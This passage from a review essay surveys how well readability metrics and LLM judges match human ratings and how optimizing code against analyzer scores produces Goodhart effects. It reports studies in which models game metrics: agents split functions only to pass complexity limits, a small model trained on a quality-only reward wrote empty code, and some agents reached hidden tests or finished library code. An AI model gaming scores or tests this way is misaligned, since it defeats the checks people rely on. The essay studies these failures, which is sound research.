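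A majority found 93 snippets readable and 16 unreadable, and Sergeyuk and colleagues dropped the other 11 because the votes were too close. They compared these verdicts with the output of four models: Posnett and colleagues' formula, a model by Jonathan Dorn that also uses visual patterns, a 104-feature model by Scalabrino and colleagues, and a neural network by Mi and colleagues. Since a model that labeled every snippet readable would be right 85% of the time, they measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for guessing.

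| Model | Snippets it called readable (of 120) | Agreement with programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Posnett and colleagues | 118 | −0.04 |
| Dorn | 77 | −0.04 |
| Scalabrino and colleagues | 73 | 0.33 |
| Mi and colleagues | 82 | 0.03 |

Three of the four models did no better than guessing, partly because of where they set the cutoff between readable and unreadable code. Posnett and colleagues' formula classified only two snippets as unreadable, so it could have scored at most about 0.33 even if the programmers had agreed with it on both. All four figures are also imprecise because there were only 16 unreadable snippets.

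Ranking snippets avoids the problem of the dividing line. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, correlated the models' scores with human ratings on six datasets. One, called JetBrains, contains 119 Java snippets that appear to be Sergeyuk and colleagues' AI-written code. Another contains 304 human-written Java classes from a dataset by Schnappinger and colleagues, which was not used to build the original four models.

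| Model | Human-written classes | JetBrains snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Posnett and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Dorn | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Scalabrino and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Mi and colleagues | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Number of statements | −0.57 | −0.28 |

All four models did worse on the JetBrains snippets, and the scores from two of them correlated slightly negatively with the human ratings. Noise in the ratings can't be the main reason. Individual programmers disagreed a lot (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but averaging 23 votes raises the reliability to roughly 0.8. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol also reached a correlation of 0.60 on the same snippets, which shows that the ratings are at least partly predictable.

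This is the best evidence that existing metrics lose accuracy on AI-written code, but the two datasets differ in more than authorship. Whole classes vary greatly in length, while the snippets were limited to 50 lines. The correlation between length alone and the ratings also fell by half. A fair test would need human solutions to the same puzzles, with the same length limit and raters.

Wang and Barr's data also include a program that calculates the day of the week in very little code by hiding a table of month offsets inside a text string. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible score, while four older readability models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles. Selecting code by these models could therefore favor programs like this one. The program's trick resembles the version of `shipping_cost` that looks up the fee at a calculated position.

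### How well LLM judges match human ratings

Early results for LLM judges were poor. In *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to score 656 snippets from 0 to 20 and briefly explain each score. The researchers varied the wording of the prompts, the randomness of the answers and whether the model played a junior or senior developer, which produced 1.4 million evaluations. The snippets came from older datasets of human-written code, so the experiment tested the judges under favorable conditions.

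*From Metrics to Models* (2026), a conference summary of the same project, reports correlations between the judges' scores and human ratings of 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. The Java correlation is weak, though the summary calls it moderate. In the normal model of best-of-n, choosing the highest-scored of a thousand Java candidates would improve the human rating by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 for Python. Prompts that listed what developers care about made the judges' explanations more complete but their scores more variable. The judges were models of the GPT-4o generation, and six of the ten had 7 billion parameters or fewer.

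Newer judges are much better. Wang and Barr gave GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the best simple prompt from that earlier work and averaged three scores per snippet. They also built BTTF, a linear regression on 11 features, five of which measure how hard parts of the code are for a small language model to predict.

| Dataset | Snippets | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | BTTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
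| Buse and Weimer | 100 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Scalabrino and colleagues | 200 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Dorn | 360 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Schnappinger and colleagues | 304 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| JetBrains | 119 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Wang and Barr's own | 17 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

The figures for BTTF come from training it on five datasets and testing it on the sixth. They may still slightly overstate its performance, because Wang and Barr chose its features using all six.

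GPT-6.1 Sol's average as a judge is only slightly higher than the 0.53 for the three-variable formula that Posnett and colleagues published in 2011. But the comparison favors the formula, which was fitted to Buse and Weimer's ratings. Without that dataset, the judge averages 0.60 and the formula 0.48.

The judge's weak result on Buse and Weimer's snippets is odd because each snippet has over a hundred ratings. In one case, human raters put a three-statement snippet at the 15th percentile, while both judges put it near the 85th. GPT-6.1 Sol identified the one-letter name, the unexplained values and the 116-character last line, but gave the snippet 18 out of 20. Buse and Weimer's raters were students, while the JetBrains raters were mostly professional programmers, so the judge's scores may reflect professionals' taste. It may also score short code from real projects more leniently.

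Wang and Barr also damaged 200 classes from well-maintained projects in 13 ways, such as by worsening names or removing comments. When they worsened names in Java code, GPT-6.1 Sol lowered its score 99% of the time and Posnett and colleagues' formula only 33% of the time. This is encouraging for judges because the task stays the same. But nobody tested readers on the damaged code, garbled names are easy to spot, and the experiment doesn't show whether superficial edits can raise a judge's score.

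BTTF scores code as less readable when its names and values are surprising, which could be a weakness on machine-written code. In Improta and colleagues' data, less predictable human code had very slightly more defects at equal length. In DeepSeek-Coder's Python, however, the most predictable code had more defects, because the model kept repeating the same faulty boilerplate. Defects are not a measure of readability, so this result is only a reason to check how well BTTF works on machine-written code.

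All these correlations are with opinions rather than comprehension, and the opinions are unreliable. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) found that up to a third of developers' readability evaluations were self-contradictory.

### Metrics that disagree about the same code

Outside isolated functions, the metrics often contradict one another. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, gave coding agents 100 tasks from real Python projects. Each agent started from an old version of a project and had up to 20 rounds to add the features that human developers added over the next 233 days, on average. Chen and colleagues tried 20 models and, for the tasks each one solved, compared its code with the human version. Fifteen models scored above the human code on Pylint more often than below it, but all 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index.

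Chen and colleagues read too much into the index when they conclude that the agents' code is clean on the surface and complex underneath. The index gives little weight to branching, so a low value mostly means long files or functions. The human developers may have split their code into more and smaller pieces, which improves the index whether or not it helps a reader. The agents also changed fewer lines than the humans did. A reviewer might welcome a smaller change, but Chen and colleagues interpret it as neglect of structure.

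AI-written code scores higher than human code on the Maintainability Index when models write single functions, and lower when they extend whole projects. Both results can be correct, because the tasks and models differ. But anyone who wants to show that AI-written code is more maintainable, or less, can cite one of them.

Some researchers have tried to measure maintainability by what happens when code is later changed. Chen and colleagues recorded how often agents broke features that had worked before, and most models did so in more than three quarters of the tasks. *MaintainCoder* (2025) describes a benchmark that changes a program's requirements after a model has written it, then measures how much of the code has to change and whether the result passes new tests. Static metrics did not reflect this effort, and some moved in opposite directions, so they cannot all have measured maintainability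 correctly. These outcomes are better evidence of maintainability than a static score, but code that an agent can easily modify may still be hard for a person to understand.

Marchezan and colleagues compared versions of 50 projects, half in Java and half in Python, from 2021, 2024 and 2026. By 2026, all of the projects had traces of coding agents. Between 2021 and 2026, code smells (SonarQube's warnings about maintainability) fell by 7% per function, and SonarQube's estimate of the time needed to fix them fell by 11%. Only the fall in code smells held up in a second statistical test. Neither cyclomatic nor cognitive complexity changed significantly.

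This fits the *SWE-CI* result, where agents also did better on an analyzer's rules than on a structural metric. The comparison is between periods, though, not between AI and human authors. Each snapshot contains most of the older code, which would hide even a large change in what developers and agents now write. All the projects had automated build and test systems, so agents may have seen and fixed analyzer warnings. In that case, the improvement would partly reflect feedback from the metric rather than the agents' normal style.

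### Readability edits that worsen the scores

Horikawa and colleagues studied edits that coding agents described as improving readability. Out of 1.4 million commits (saved sets of changes) by agents, they found 4,115 whose descriptions contained words like "readability" or "clarity". They measured the code before and after the edit in 403 of these commits, all involving Python.

| Metric | Commits in which it got worse | Median change | Mean change |
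|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability Index | 56.1% | −0.12 | −3.25 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 42.7% | 0 | +3.13 |
| Lines of code | 71.5% | +6 | +27.6 |

Cyclomatic complexity improved in only 9.7% of the commits. That is surprising, because when Horikawa and colleagues read a sample of 231 commits, they classified 42.4% as dealing with complex, long or inadequate logic, compared with 18.2% of human edits. (The comparison exaggerates the difference, since an agent's commit could count in several categories and the agents' percentages add up to 126%. Scaled to 100%, the agents' figure would be about 34%.)

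Horikawa and colleagues conclude that the edits often degraded quality. The typical effect was tiny, however. Adding 2.6 source lines, the median increase, to a 200-line file would by itself lower the index by 0.12. The means are much larger than the medians, so a few big commits account for most of the change. An edit that adds dozens of lines probably does more than improve readability, and the researchers warn that some commits include unrelated changes.

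Even an edit made only for readability can lower the Maintainability Index. The flat version of `shipping_cost` is probably a little easier to read than the nested original, but its two extra lines lower its score by about 2 points out of 100. Naming its unexplained numbers would add three lines and lower the score by about 2 more. If an agent had made these edits, Horikawa and colleagues would have counted them as a deterioration.

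So when a score gets worse after a readability edit, either the edit or the metric may be at fault. Let h be the share of edits that really help readers, f the share of helpful edits that lower the index, and t the share of the other edits that lower it. The share of all edits that lower the index is then

q = h f + (1 − h) t

Horikawa and colleagues found that the index fell for 56.1% of edits (q = 0.561). They did not measure the share of edits that helped, or how often the index fell for helpful edits and for the rest. q would be 0.561 if 90% of the edits helped and the index fell for 55% of those and 66% of the rest. The agents would then have done well, and the index would be nearly useless. q would also be 0.561 if only 40% of the edits helped and the index fell for 30% of those and 73.5% of the rest. The agents would then have done badly, and the index would be a fairly good guide.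 A larger sample of commits would measure q more precisely but would not make either explanation more likely.

Horikawa and colleagues suggest adding agents that monitor code size and Halstead complexity and reject edits that increase the reader's mental load. If these metrics measure readability poorly, such a filter would reject useful edits. It would also turn the metrics into targets, and experiments are needed to show how agents respond to that kind of feedback.

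Only a measure of comprehension can show whether the agents' readability edits make code easier to understand. An experimenter could take commits that contain only such edits, show each reader either the old or the new version at random, and ask what the code does. If readers understand the new version better even where the index fell, the index was wrong about those edits, whereas worse comprehension would mean that the agents made the code worse.

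## Experiments with selection and feedback on metric scores

A team can use a metric to improve a language model's code without retraining the model. With selection, the team asks for several versions of a function and keeps the one with the best score. With revision, it shows the model an analyzer's report on its code and asks for a better version.

Only revision can produce causal Goodhart effects, because a model that revises code to remove a warning might remove only the warning.

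### Choosing among finished programs

In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) compared both approaches on the same tasks. The main experiment used four models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and two versions of Google's Gemma 4, with 31 and 26 billion parameters. Each technique had a budget of 1, 4, 8 or 16 calls to the model per task. Without a fixed budget, a technique that calls the model four times may look good only because it had four chances.

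Kadam used best-of-n selection. A script discarded candidates that failed the examples in the task description, then kept the one with the fewest findings, weighted by seriousness, from Pylint and two security analyzers, Bandit and Safety. The main outcome was the number of maintainability issues per thousand lines in SonarQube. That count overlaps with the selection rule because SonarQube also takes in the three analyzers' reports. Kadam therefore added measures the rule did not use: cognitive complexity, two security tests, ratings from 1 to 5 by two LLM judges (Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol), and human ratings of 440 programs on the same scale.

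Choosing the best of four attempts lowered the issue count by 25% to 29% compared with a single attempt, depending on the model. The Opus judge's rating rose by 0.31 to 0.74 points. Cognitive complexity hardly changed from its initial averages of between 8 and 11, falling by less than one point on three models and rising by 0.2 on the fourth.

Unlike the functions in the correlation studies, all the candidates for a task did the same job, so the higher ratings suggest that analyzer findings carry some information within a task, at least about what a judge will like. But part of the gain may come from the examples that candidates had to pass, since a judge may also prefer code that works.

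The issue count kept falling with 8 and 16 candidates. But as the number of candidates grew, best-of-n on both Gemma models solved fewer tasks in HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems with hidden tests. On the larger Gemma, the share of programs that were both working and secure also fell beyond four candidates. Kadam attributes the drop in correctness to the selection rule being an imperfect check.

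The regressional effect alone would not produce a decline, so if the decline is real, it has another cause. Programs with fewer findings may more often fail to handle unusual inputs. The winners were 2% to 13% shorter than single attempts, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. The decline is also small: with four candidates, the two Gemma models scored 2 to 3 points below a single attempt, which is within the margin of error. These scores measure correctness, so the decline doesn't show that the winners became harder to read.

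Selecting from sixteen candidates applies very little pressure, with a divergence of 1.8 compared with 5.9 for a thousand. For maintainability, the published curves plot the issue count, so they don't show whether the judges' ratings also kept rising. The experiment supports the regressional prediction for small searches but does not test the extremal one.

Kadam also tried techniques that do not involve a metric:

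- adding an instruction to write maintainable code
- having the model plan the program first
- having it criticize and revise its own work
- adding a second model call in the role of reviewer
- supplying passages from a style guide

With a single call, the instruction raised the number of issues by 4.0 to 7.1 per thousand lines and made programs 9% to 14% longer. Kadam also compared each technique, using four calls, with best-of-four on cognitive complexity, the Opus judge's rating and the two security tests, for all four models. Best-of-four was at least as good in 13 to 16 of the 16 comparisons, depending on the technique. In a separate test of 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma, only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, about as many as would be expected by chance, and 22 did worse. Much of the improvement that researchers have credited to such techniques may therefore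 come from having more attempts.

### Revising code to satisfy an analyzer

The analyzer loop clearly beat best-of-n on the issue count. In this loop, the model wrote a program, received up to three findings, listed with security problems first, and revised the code. The loop kept a revision only if it passed the examples in the task description and had fewer findings. The resulting programs had 61.3% to 63.5% fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines than programs written in a single attempt.

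| Model | Issues, single attempt | Issues, best of four | Issues, analyzer loop | Judge, single attempt | Judge, best of four | Judge, analyzer loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

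The loop's programs had about half as many issues as the best-of-four winners, but the Opus judge rated them 0.17 to 0.54 points lower for all four models. The second judge also rated them lower for three of the four. Cognitive complexity was better for one model, worse for another and about the same for the other two.

Averaged over the four models, selection removed 7.2 issues per thousand lines and raised the rating by 0.46 points, while the loop removed 16.5 issues and raised the rating by 0.13. The rating therefore rose about eight times as much per issue removed with selection as with the loop.

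Causal Goodhart predicts this pattern. When a program happens to have few issues, that is a sign that the model also did well in other ways, but editing out an issue doesn't improve the program's other qualities. For example, gpt-oss-120b with the loop had 11.3 issues per thousand lines, about half as many as Opus 5.5 had in a single attempt, but its rating was lower (3.75 against 4.30). Kadam also scored single attempts by nine more models. Across all thirteen, models that solved more programming contest problems tended to have fewer issues (a correlation of −0.96) and higher ratings (0.90). Ability is a cause of both, and the loop lowers the issue count of a weaker model's code to that of a stronger model's without improving the weaker model's ability.

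This is close to the proposed test for the causal effect, which compares selected code with edited code. But that test requires both to have the same score, and the loop's programs had much better scores. Perhaps the first few issues matter a lot to readability and the rest are trivial, in which case selection would also stop helping once it reached issue counts as low as the loop's. Checking this would require running best-of-n with enough candidates for its winners to match the loop's scores, which would be around 60 in the normal model.

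The human ratings were 0.14 points lower for the loop than for best-of-four, with a margin of error of about 0.26. The interval, from −0.40 to +0.12, doesn't confirm that the loop's code was worse, but it makes it unlikely that the code was noticeably better. Halving the issue count brought no visible benefit, which is surprising because the count had a rank correlation of −0.81 with Kadam's own ratings across the 440 programs.

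The loop also lowered correctness on the older HumanEval+ problems for three models. Although its programs had to pass the public examples, their solve rate was 5 to 10 points lower than that of single attempts. On gpt-oss-120b, it was 3.6 points higher. No technique made a detectable difference on contest problems published after the models' training. Kadam offers two explanations, that the models may have seen the HumanEval+ problems in training, or that the strongest models already scored so high that their scores had more room to fall than to rise.

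These results come from a single author, who works for the software company Cerby. The other human raters were colleagues, and all of them judged how readable the code looked without having to show that they understood it. The maintainability scores also include programs that failed their tests, so a technique that broke programs could score better if the broken ones were short. This might make the loop's issue count look better than it should, but it doesn't explain the lower ratings. The budgets were also slightly unequal, because revision techniques often stopped early and used only about 60% of their calls on average.

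### Passing the analyzer without improving the code

Kadam adapted the loop from *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o revised its solutions to 470 Python tasks for up to ten rounds. In each round, the loop marked some of the Pylint and Bandit findings in the code and kept the new version if its weighted total of findings was no worse. A version that failed any test scored minus infinity.

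When the model received five findings per round, the share of programs with at least one Pylint convention message fell from 86% to 11%, and the share that passed their tests rose from 37% to 47%. This is one of the few such loops reported to have improved both. But the prompts also included error details from failed tests, and the model had ten chances to use them, so the rise in correctness is weak evidence that the analyzer's advice helped programs pass.

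The tests also protected fewer programs than the scoring rule suggests. If the old and new versions both failed the tests, the loop kept the one with fewer findings. More than half of the programs still failed at the end, so for most programs the loop was minimizing findings without requiring the code to work.

In one example from the paper, the original function counted the rows in a database table and pasted the table's name into its query, which Bandit flagged as a security risk. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder, and Blyth and colleagues treat the finding as resolved. But SQLite, the database in the example, does not accept placeholders for table names, so the new function can't count the rows, and only a test that ran it would reveal this.

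Blyth and colleagues call the fall in convention messages an improvement in readability, but they measured readability only by the messages that the model had been told to fix. GPT-4o resolved 83% to 89% of the messages about missing descriptions, which Pylint raises whether or not a description would help a reader. A few problems became more common during the revisions, including functions with too many branches. The study shows that a model can easily reduce the number of messages it is told to fix, but without readers or a second measure, it can't show whether the reduction is causal Goodhart.

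Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, found that when an analyzer's advice conflicts with what the program is supposed to do, models tend to follow the analyzer and break the program. They recommend filtering out such alerts before the model sees them, but this requires knowing which alerts are wrong.

Human reviewers are stricter than an analyzer. *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?* (Wadhwa, Pradhan and colleagues, 2023) describes CORE, a tool that revises code and then selects among the revisions. For each file that the analyzer CodeQL had flagged, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 10 revisions based on CodeQL's instructions for fixing the problem. CORE discarded the revisions that CodeQL still flagged, and GPT-4 ranked the rest by how likely a developer was to accept them.

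Kadam reports that reviewers in the user study rejected 55.11% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL. Wadhwa and colleagues, counting files instead of revisions, report that CORE could revise 59.2% of the Python files in a way that satisfied both the analyzer and a reviewer. They explain that a revision can fix the flagged problem but also make unwanted changes elsewhere. For instance, a model asked to correct how a class compares its objects might also rewrite the method that the class uses to look them up.

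The rejections show that passing the analyzer is weak evidence of good code, but they don't isolate a Goodhart effect. Reviewers could reject a readable revision because it changed what the program does. The study also had no comparison group of revisions that the model wrote without the analyzer's instructions. If reviewers had rejected just as many of those, the cause would be the model's tendency to make unnecessary changes, not its optimization for the metric.

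*From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model repeatedly refactored code for readability without a score to aim for. When the code was already well structured, the model removed comments and renamed identifiers in the first rounds. It changed very little in later rounds but never stopped completely.

*From Metrics to Improvement* (Islam, Soveizi and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback system for research software in which a simpler failure occurred. Kadam reports that effectively empty output scored 100 on the Maintainability Index, with no code smells. The formula predicts this extreme, and it is the clearest case of extremal Goodhart in these experiments because nobody had established a link between the index and readability for programs with no content. Even a weak test would reject an empty program, so this failure threatens only systems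 that rank code by score alone.

*REFINE* (2026) reports that a group of AI agents working from static analysis reduced the number of code smells in all three model configurations tested. The agents did not consistently improve maintainability, program length, average method length or Halstead effort, a measure derived from the same symbol counts as Halstead volume. The paper concludes that a reduction in smells "should not be treated as a proxy for general software quality improvement".

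### Complexity limits and function splitting

A limit on cyclomatic complexity is a single number, while an analyzer's findings mix many rules, so it is easier to see how a model meets the limit. The relevant experiments use erosion, a measure that *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) introduced to track what happens when coding agents keep extending their own programs. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and must build on its earlier code.

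Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in highly complex functions. Each function has a mass,

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(source lines)

and erosion is the total mass of the functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions. `shipping_cost` has a complexity of 5 and 9 lines, so its mass is 15. If the only other function in the program has a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, its mass is 72, and the erosion is 72/87, or 0.83.

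An obvious way to improve the score is to split functions that exceed the cutoff of 10. A function with a complexity of 12 contains 11 decisions. A programmer can move 5 of them into one function and 6 into another, giving those functions complexities of 6 and 7. Erosion then falls from 0.83 to 0, although the program still contains all 11 decisions.

Orlanski and colleagues did not show the agents their scores, so their main results describe code that nobody had optimized for erosion. Erosion averaged 0.68 across 15 models, compared with 0.34 in 473 Python projects from GitHub. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs and over the history of 53% of the projects. Part of the gap may be due to program size, since one huge function makes up a larger share of a small program.

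Telling agents to avoid bad habits reduced erosion without giving them a score. With a prompt that listed patterns of wordy and overcomplicated code, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. However, the share of stages at which its code passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Erosion started lower but usually still grew from stage to stage.

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) gave agents measurements of their own code. After every turn in which an agent changed code, a tool listed the changed functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 6 and asked the agent to bring them down to 6 or lower. In other runs, agents received a report on lines that their tests did not reach, both reports, or nothing. The most important comparison is with agents that received only a reminder, which gave the same general advice as the complexity report, such as to simplify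 nested code and to move separate responsibilities into clearly named helper functions, but no measurements.

Four models worked on SlopCodeBench and on Commit0, where an agent rebuilds a Python library from its specification. The figures below compare the complexity report with the reminder.

| Benchmark and model | Erosion with reminder | Change with complexity report | Share of change left after undoing splits | Branches | Lines |
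|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.428 | 10% | −16% | −7% |
| SlopCodeBench, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.529 | 14% | −16% | −3% |
| SlopCodeBench, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.045 | 67% | −4% | −7% |
| SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 | 9% | −14% | −4% |
| Commit0, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.251 | −0.123 | 17% | +1% | +3% |
| Commit0, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.231 | −0.120 | 23% | 0% | +4% |
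| Commit0, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.122 | −0.070 | 17% | +4% | +6% |
| Commit0, GPT-6 Luna | 0.311 | −0.266 | 28% | −16% | −4% |

On SlopCodeBench, the report eliminated almost all erosion. To see how, Chapados and colleagues remeasured the programs from both groups of agents as if every function called from only one place were still part of its caller. For three of the four models, only 9% to 14% of the improvement remained. A larger share remained for Haiku, but the report had almost no erosion left to remove there, because the reminder alone had already lowered Haiku's score by 0.383.

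Most of the improvement therefore came from moving complexity below the threshold, though some code did become actually simpler. On SlopCodeBench, three models wrote programs with 14% to 16% fewer branches, and all four wrote slightly shorter programs. On Commit0, only Luna wrote fewer branches. The other three models wrote about as many as before or slightly more, and their programs were 3% to 6% longer. The total cyclomatic complexity of those programs probably went up, since every extra function adds one to the sum.

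Chapados and colleagues did not show agents the outcome measures, to avoid rewarding the metric that the agents were optimizing, and they cite Manheim and Garrabrant on this danger. But erosion is not an independent check, because if every function has a complexity of 6 or less, none can be above 10, and erosion is zero by definition. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, provides better evidence. It fell for three of the four models on SlopCodeBench, which suggests that the agents did more than rearrange their code.

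The complexity report had no detectable effect on correctness. Pooled over the four models, the share of hidden tests passed changed by +0.3 points on SlopCodeBench (interval −1.2 to +1.8) and by +1.0 on Commit0 (−2.0 to +4.0). When agents received both reports, the SlopCodeBench estimate was −1.7 points, and it fell to −4.0 when Chapados and colleagues counted missing results as zero, so the combination may slightly reduce correctness. Optimizing a different metric could also make erosion worse. On SlopCodeBench, erosion was 0.057 higher on average when agents received only the report on untested lines.

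In a third benchmark, where agents updated existing projects, erosion fell by only about 0.004 from a starting level of 0.33. Most of the code predated the experiment, so the agents could do little to change the total.

Splitting a function may improve the code as well as its score. In a review of the 20 largest reductions by DeepSeek and GLM, 17 divided the code into named, testable concepts. The agents had been instructed not to produce helpers like `helper_2`, and they didn't. However, da Costa and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment found that splits help readers in some programs and slow them down in others, and Chapados and colleagues had nobody read the resulting code. By the proposed tests, Chapados and colleagues' experiment shows the first half of causal Goodhart, that agents can change the metric far more than the amount of branching it is supposed to reflect. Whether readers gain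 nothing, which is the second half, remains open.

The results also don't point to the adversarial effect. The heavy splitting depended on agents seeing their scores, as gaming the metric would, but the agents were following instructions to reduce complexity by extracting functions. Some agents did look for shortcuts to the right answers. Chapados and colleagues excluded 36 Commit0 runs in which agents had reached hidden tests, finished library code or similar material. A complexity report neither rewards nor prevents this kind of cheating on correctness.

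Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, found a similar shift toward restructuring with a different metric. CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 sold by CodeScene, combines the number and severity of code smells. An agent refactored each of 24,620 contest solutions twice, once without CodeHealth reports and once with them, and never saw the tests. With the reports, it made fewer cosmetic edits and more structural ones. The share of refactorings that passed the tests and raised the score was 21 to 26 percentage points higher with the reports.

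The gain is large, but it was measured with the same metric the agent was trying to raise, and one of the three researchers works at CodeScene. Hagatulah and colleagues therefore describe it as improvement under CodeScene's rules, not as proof of better maintainability in general. The guided agent also introduced new coupling smells, which are signs that parts of the code depend too much on each other. Splitting functions that share a lot of data is a plausible cause of these smells.

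For the worst code, with a starting score below 4.9 in C++ or 7.1 in Python, the reports reduced the share of successful refactorings because more of the restructured programs failed their tests. A team that uses such a score to decide which files most need rewriting would send the agent to those programs.

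## Experiments that train models on metric scores

Training a model on metric scores changes the model, which affects every program it writes afterward, including programs that nobody scores. A feedback loop that uses the same scores improves one program at a time without changing the model.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a script gives each attempt a score, called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rewards for code into three families: results from tools such as tests and analyzers, similarity to a reference solution, and judgments by a learned model. A readability reward can be a count of analyzer findings or a learned model's judgment.

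A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an advantage

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

where r is its reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four versions of `shipping_cost` earn 0, 0, 0 and 1 because only the last one works. Its advantage is 1.73. Now suppose all four work and earn 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 because the last one has one style warning fewer. Its advantage is again 1.73. When a trivial difference in style is the only difference within a group, it pushes the model as hard as the difference between working and broken code.

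Training can also raise an output's probability much more than selection can. Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as before, so choosing among 16 candidates turns a one-in-a-million oddity into, at most, a 16-in-a-million one. Training has no such cap, and if each step raises the odds of a habit by 10%, 145 steps raise them about a millionfold. The model has to produce an output before training can reinforce it, but it can reach a strange program in stages, for example by dropping an error check, then a helper function, then the rest of the code.

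Many researchers limit this with a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026), for instance, combines such a penalty with a score from the analyzer Ruff. If the penalty has weight β, training to the optimum would multiply each program's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the program's reward, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, set β to 0.001, at which a reward difference of 0.01 would shift the odds between two programs by a factor of about 22,000. This figure only illustrates how weak a penalty can be, because their algorithm rescales rewards and their training stopped well short of the optimum.

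### Rewarding quality alone

The best-known experiment of this kind is REAL, by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using an algorithm that compares each reward with a predicted reward and not with other attempts. The reward is

r = α r_quality + (1 − α) r_function

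where r_quality is 1 if a detector finds no problems and 0 otherwise, r_function is the share of tests that the program passes, and α sets the balance between them. A program that crashes or cannot run gets −1.

Yao and colleagues built their own security detector, which traces whether user input can reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query, without being checked. For maintainability, they used MyPy, which checks Python's optional type annotations. In `def shipping_cost(order: list[Item], customer: Customer) -> int`, the annotations specify that the function takes a list of items and a customer and returns a whole number. MyPy reports missing annotations and operations that don't fit the types, such as dividing text by a number. Annotations may well help a reader, but MyPy is a very narrow readability metric because it doesn't assess names, nesting or length.

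In early experiments on PurpleLLaMA, a set of security tasks, Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone. The model learned to produce empty code or comments, in which a detector has nothing to find. They added the functionality reward in response, and later measured its effect in a controlled comparison. These are the results for 519 programming problems with MyPy as the detector:

| Model size | Reward | Passes all tests | No MyPy findings | Both |
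|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | No training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 billion | Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 billion | Quality and tests | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 3 billion | No training | 49.9% | 14.1% | 9.8% |
| 3 billion | Quality only | 46.6% | 93.8% | 44.3% |
| 3 billion | Quality and tests | 55.5% | 92.7% | 52.4% |
| 7 billion | No training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
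| 7 billion | Quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7 billion | Quality and tests | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

With the quality-only reward, nearly all the programs the smallest model wrote were clean but did not work. The two larger models lost only about three points of correctness, even though the reward did not depend on passing tests. On one set of security tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model's pass rate fell from 28% to 16%, but the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 30% to 34%.

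The reward is capped at 1, which may explain why the larger models did not switch to empty programs. An empty program and a correctly annotated one both earn 1, so a model that can reliably write annotated code gains nothing by leaving the code out. For a very small model, leaving the code out may be easier than annotating it. The Maintainability Index has no such cap and would keep rewarding shorter programs.

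Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026), in *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation*, observed a milder failure in two models with about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, which they trained on short Python problems. When the reward only penalized Ruff findings, the models could drift toward shorter programs with fewer findings, without becoming reliably more correct. As Huang and colleagues point out, longer programs give an analyzer more to report, so penalizing the raw number of findings partly penalizes length. A reward that combined Ruff with tests reduced the drift and raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by up to 13 points.

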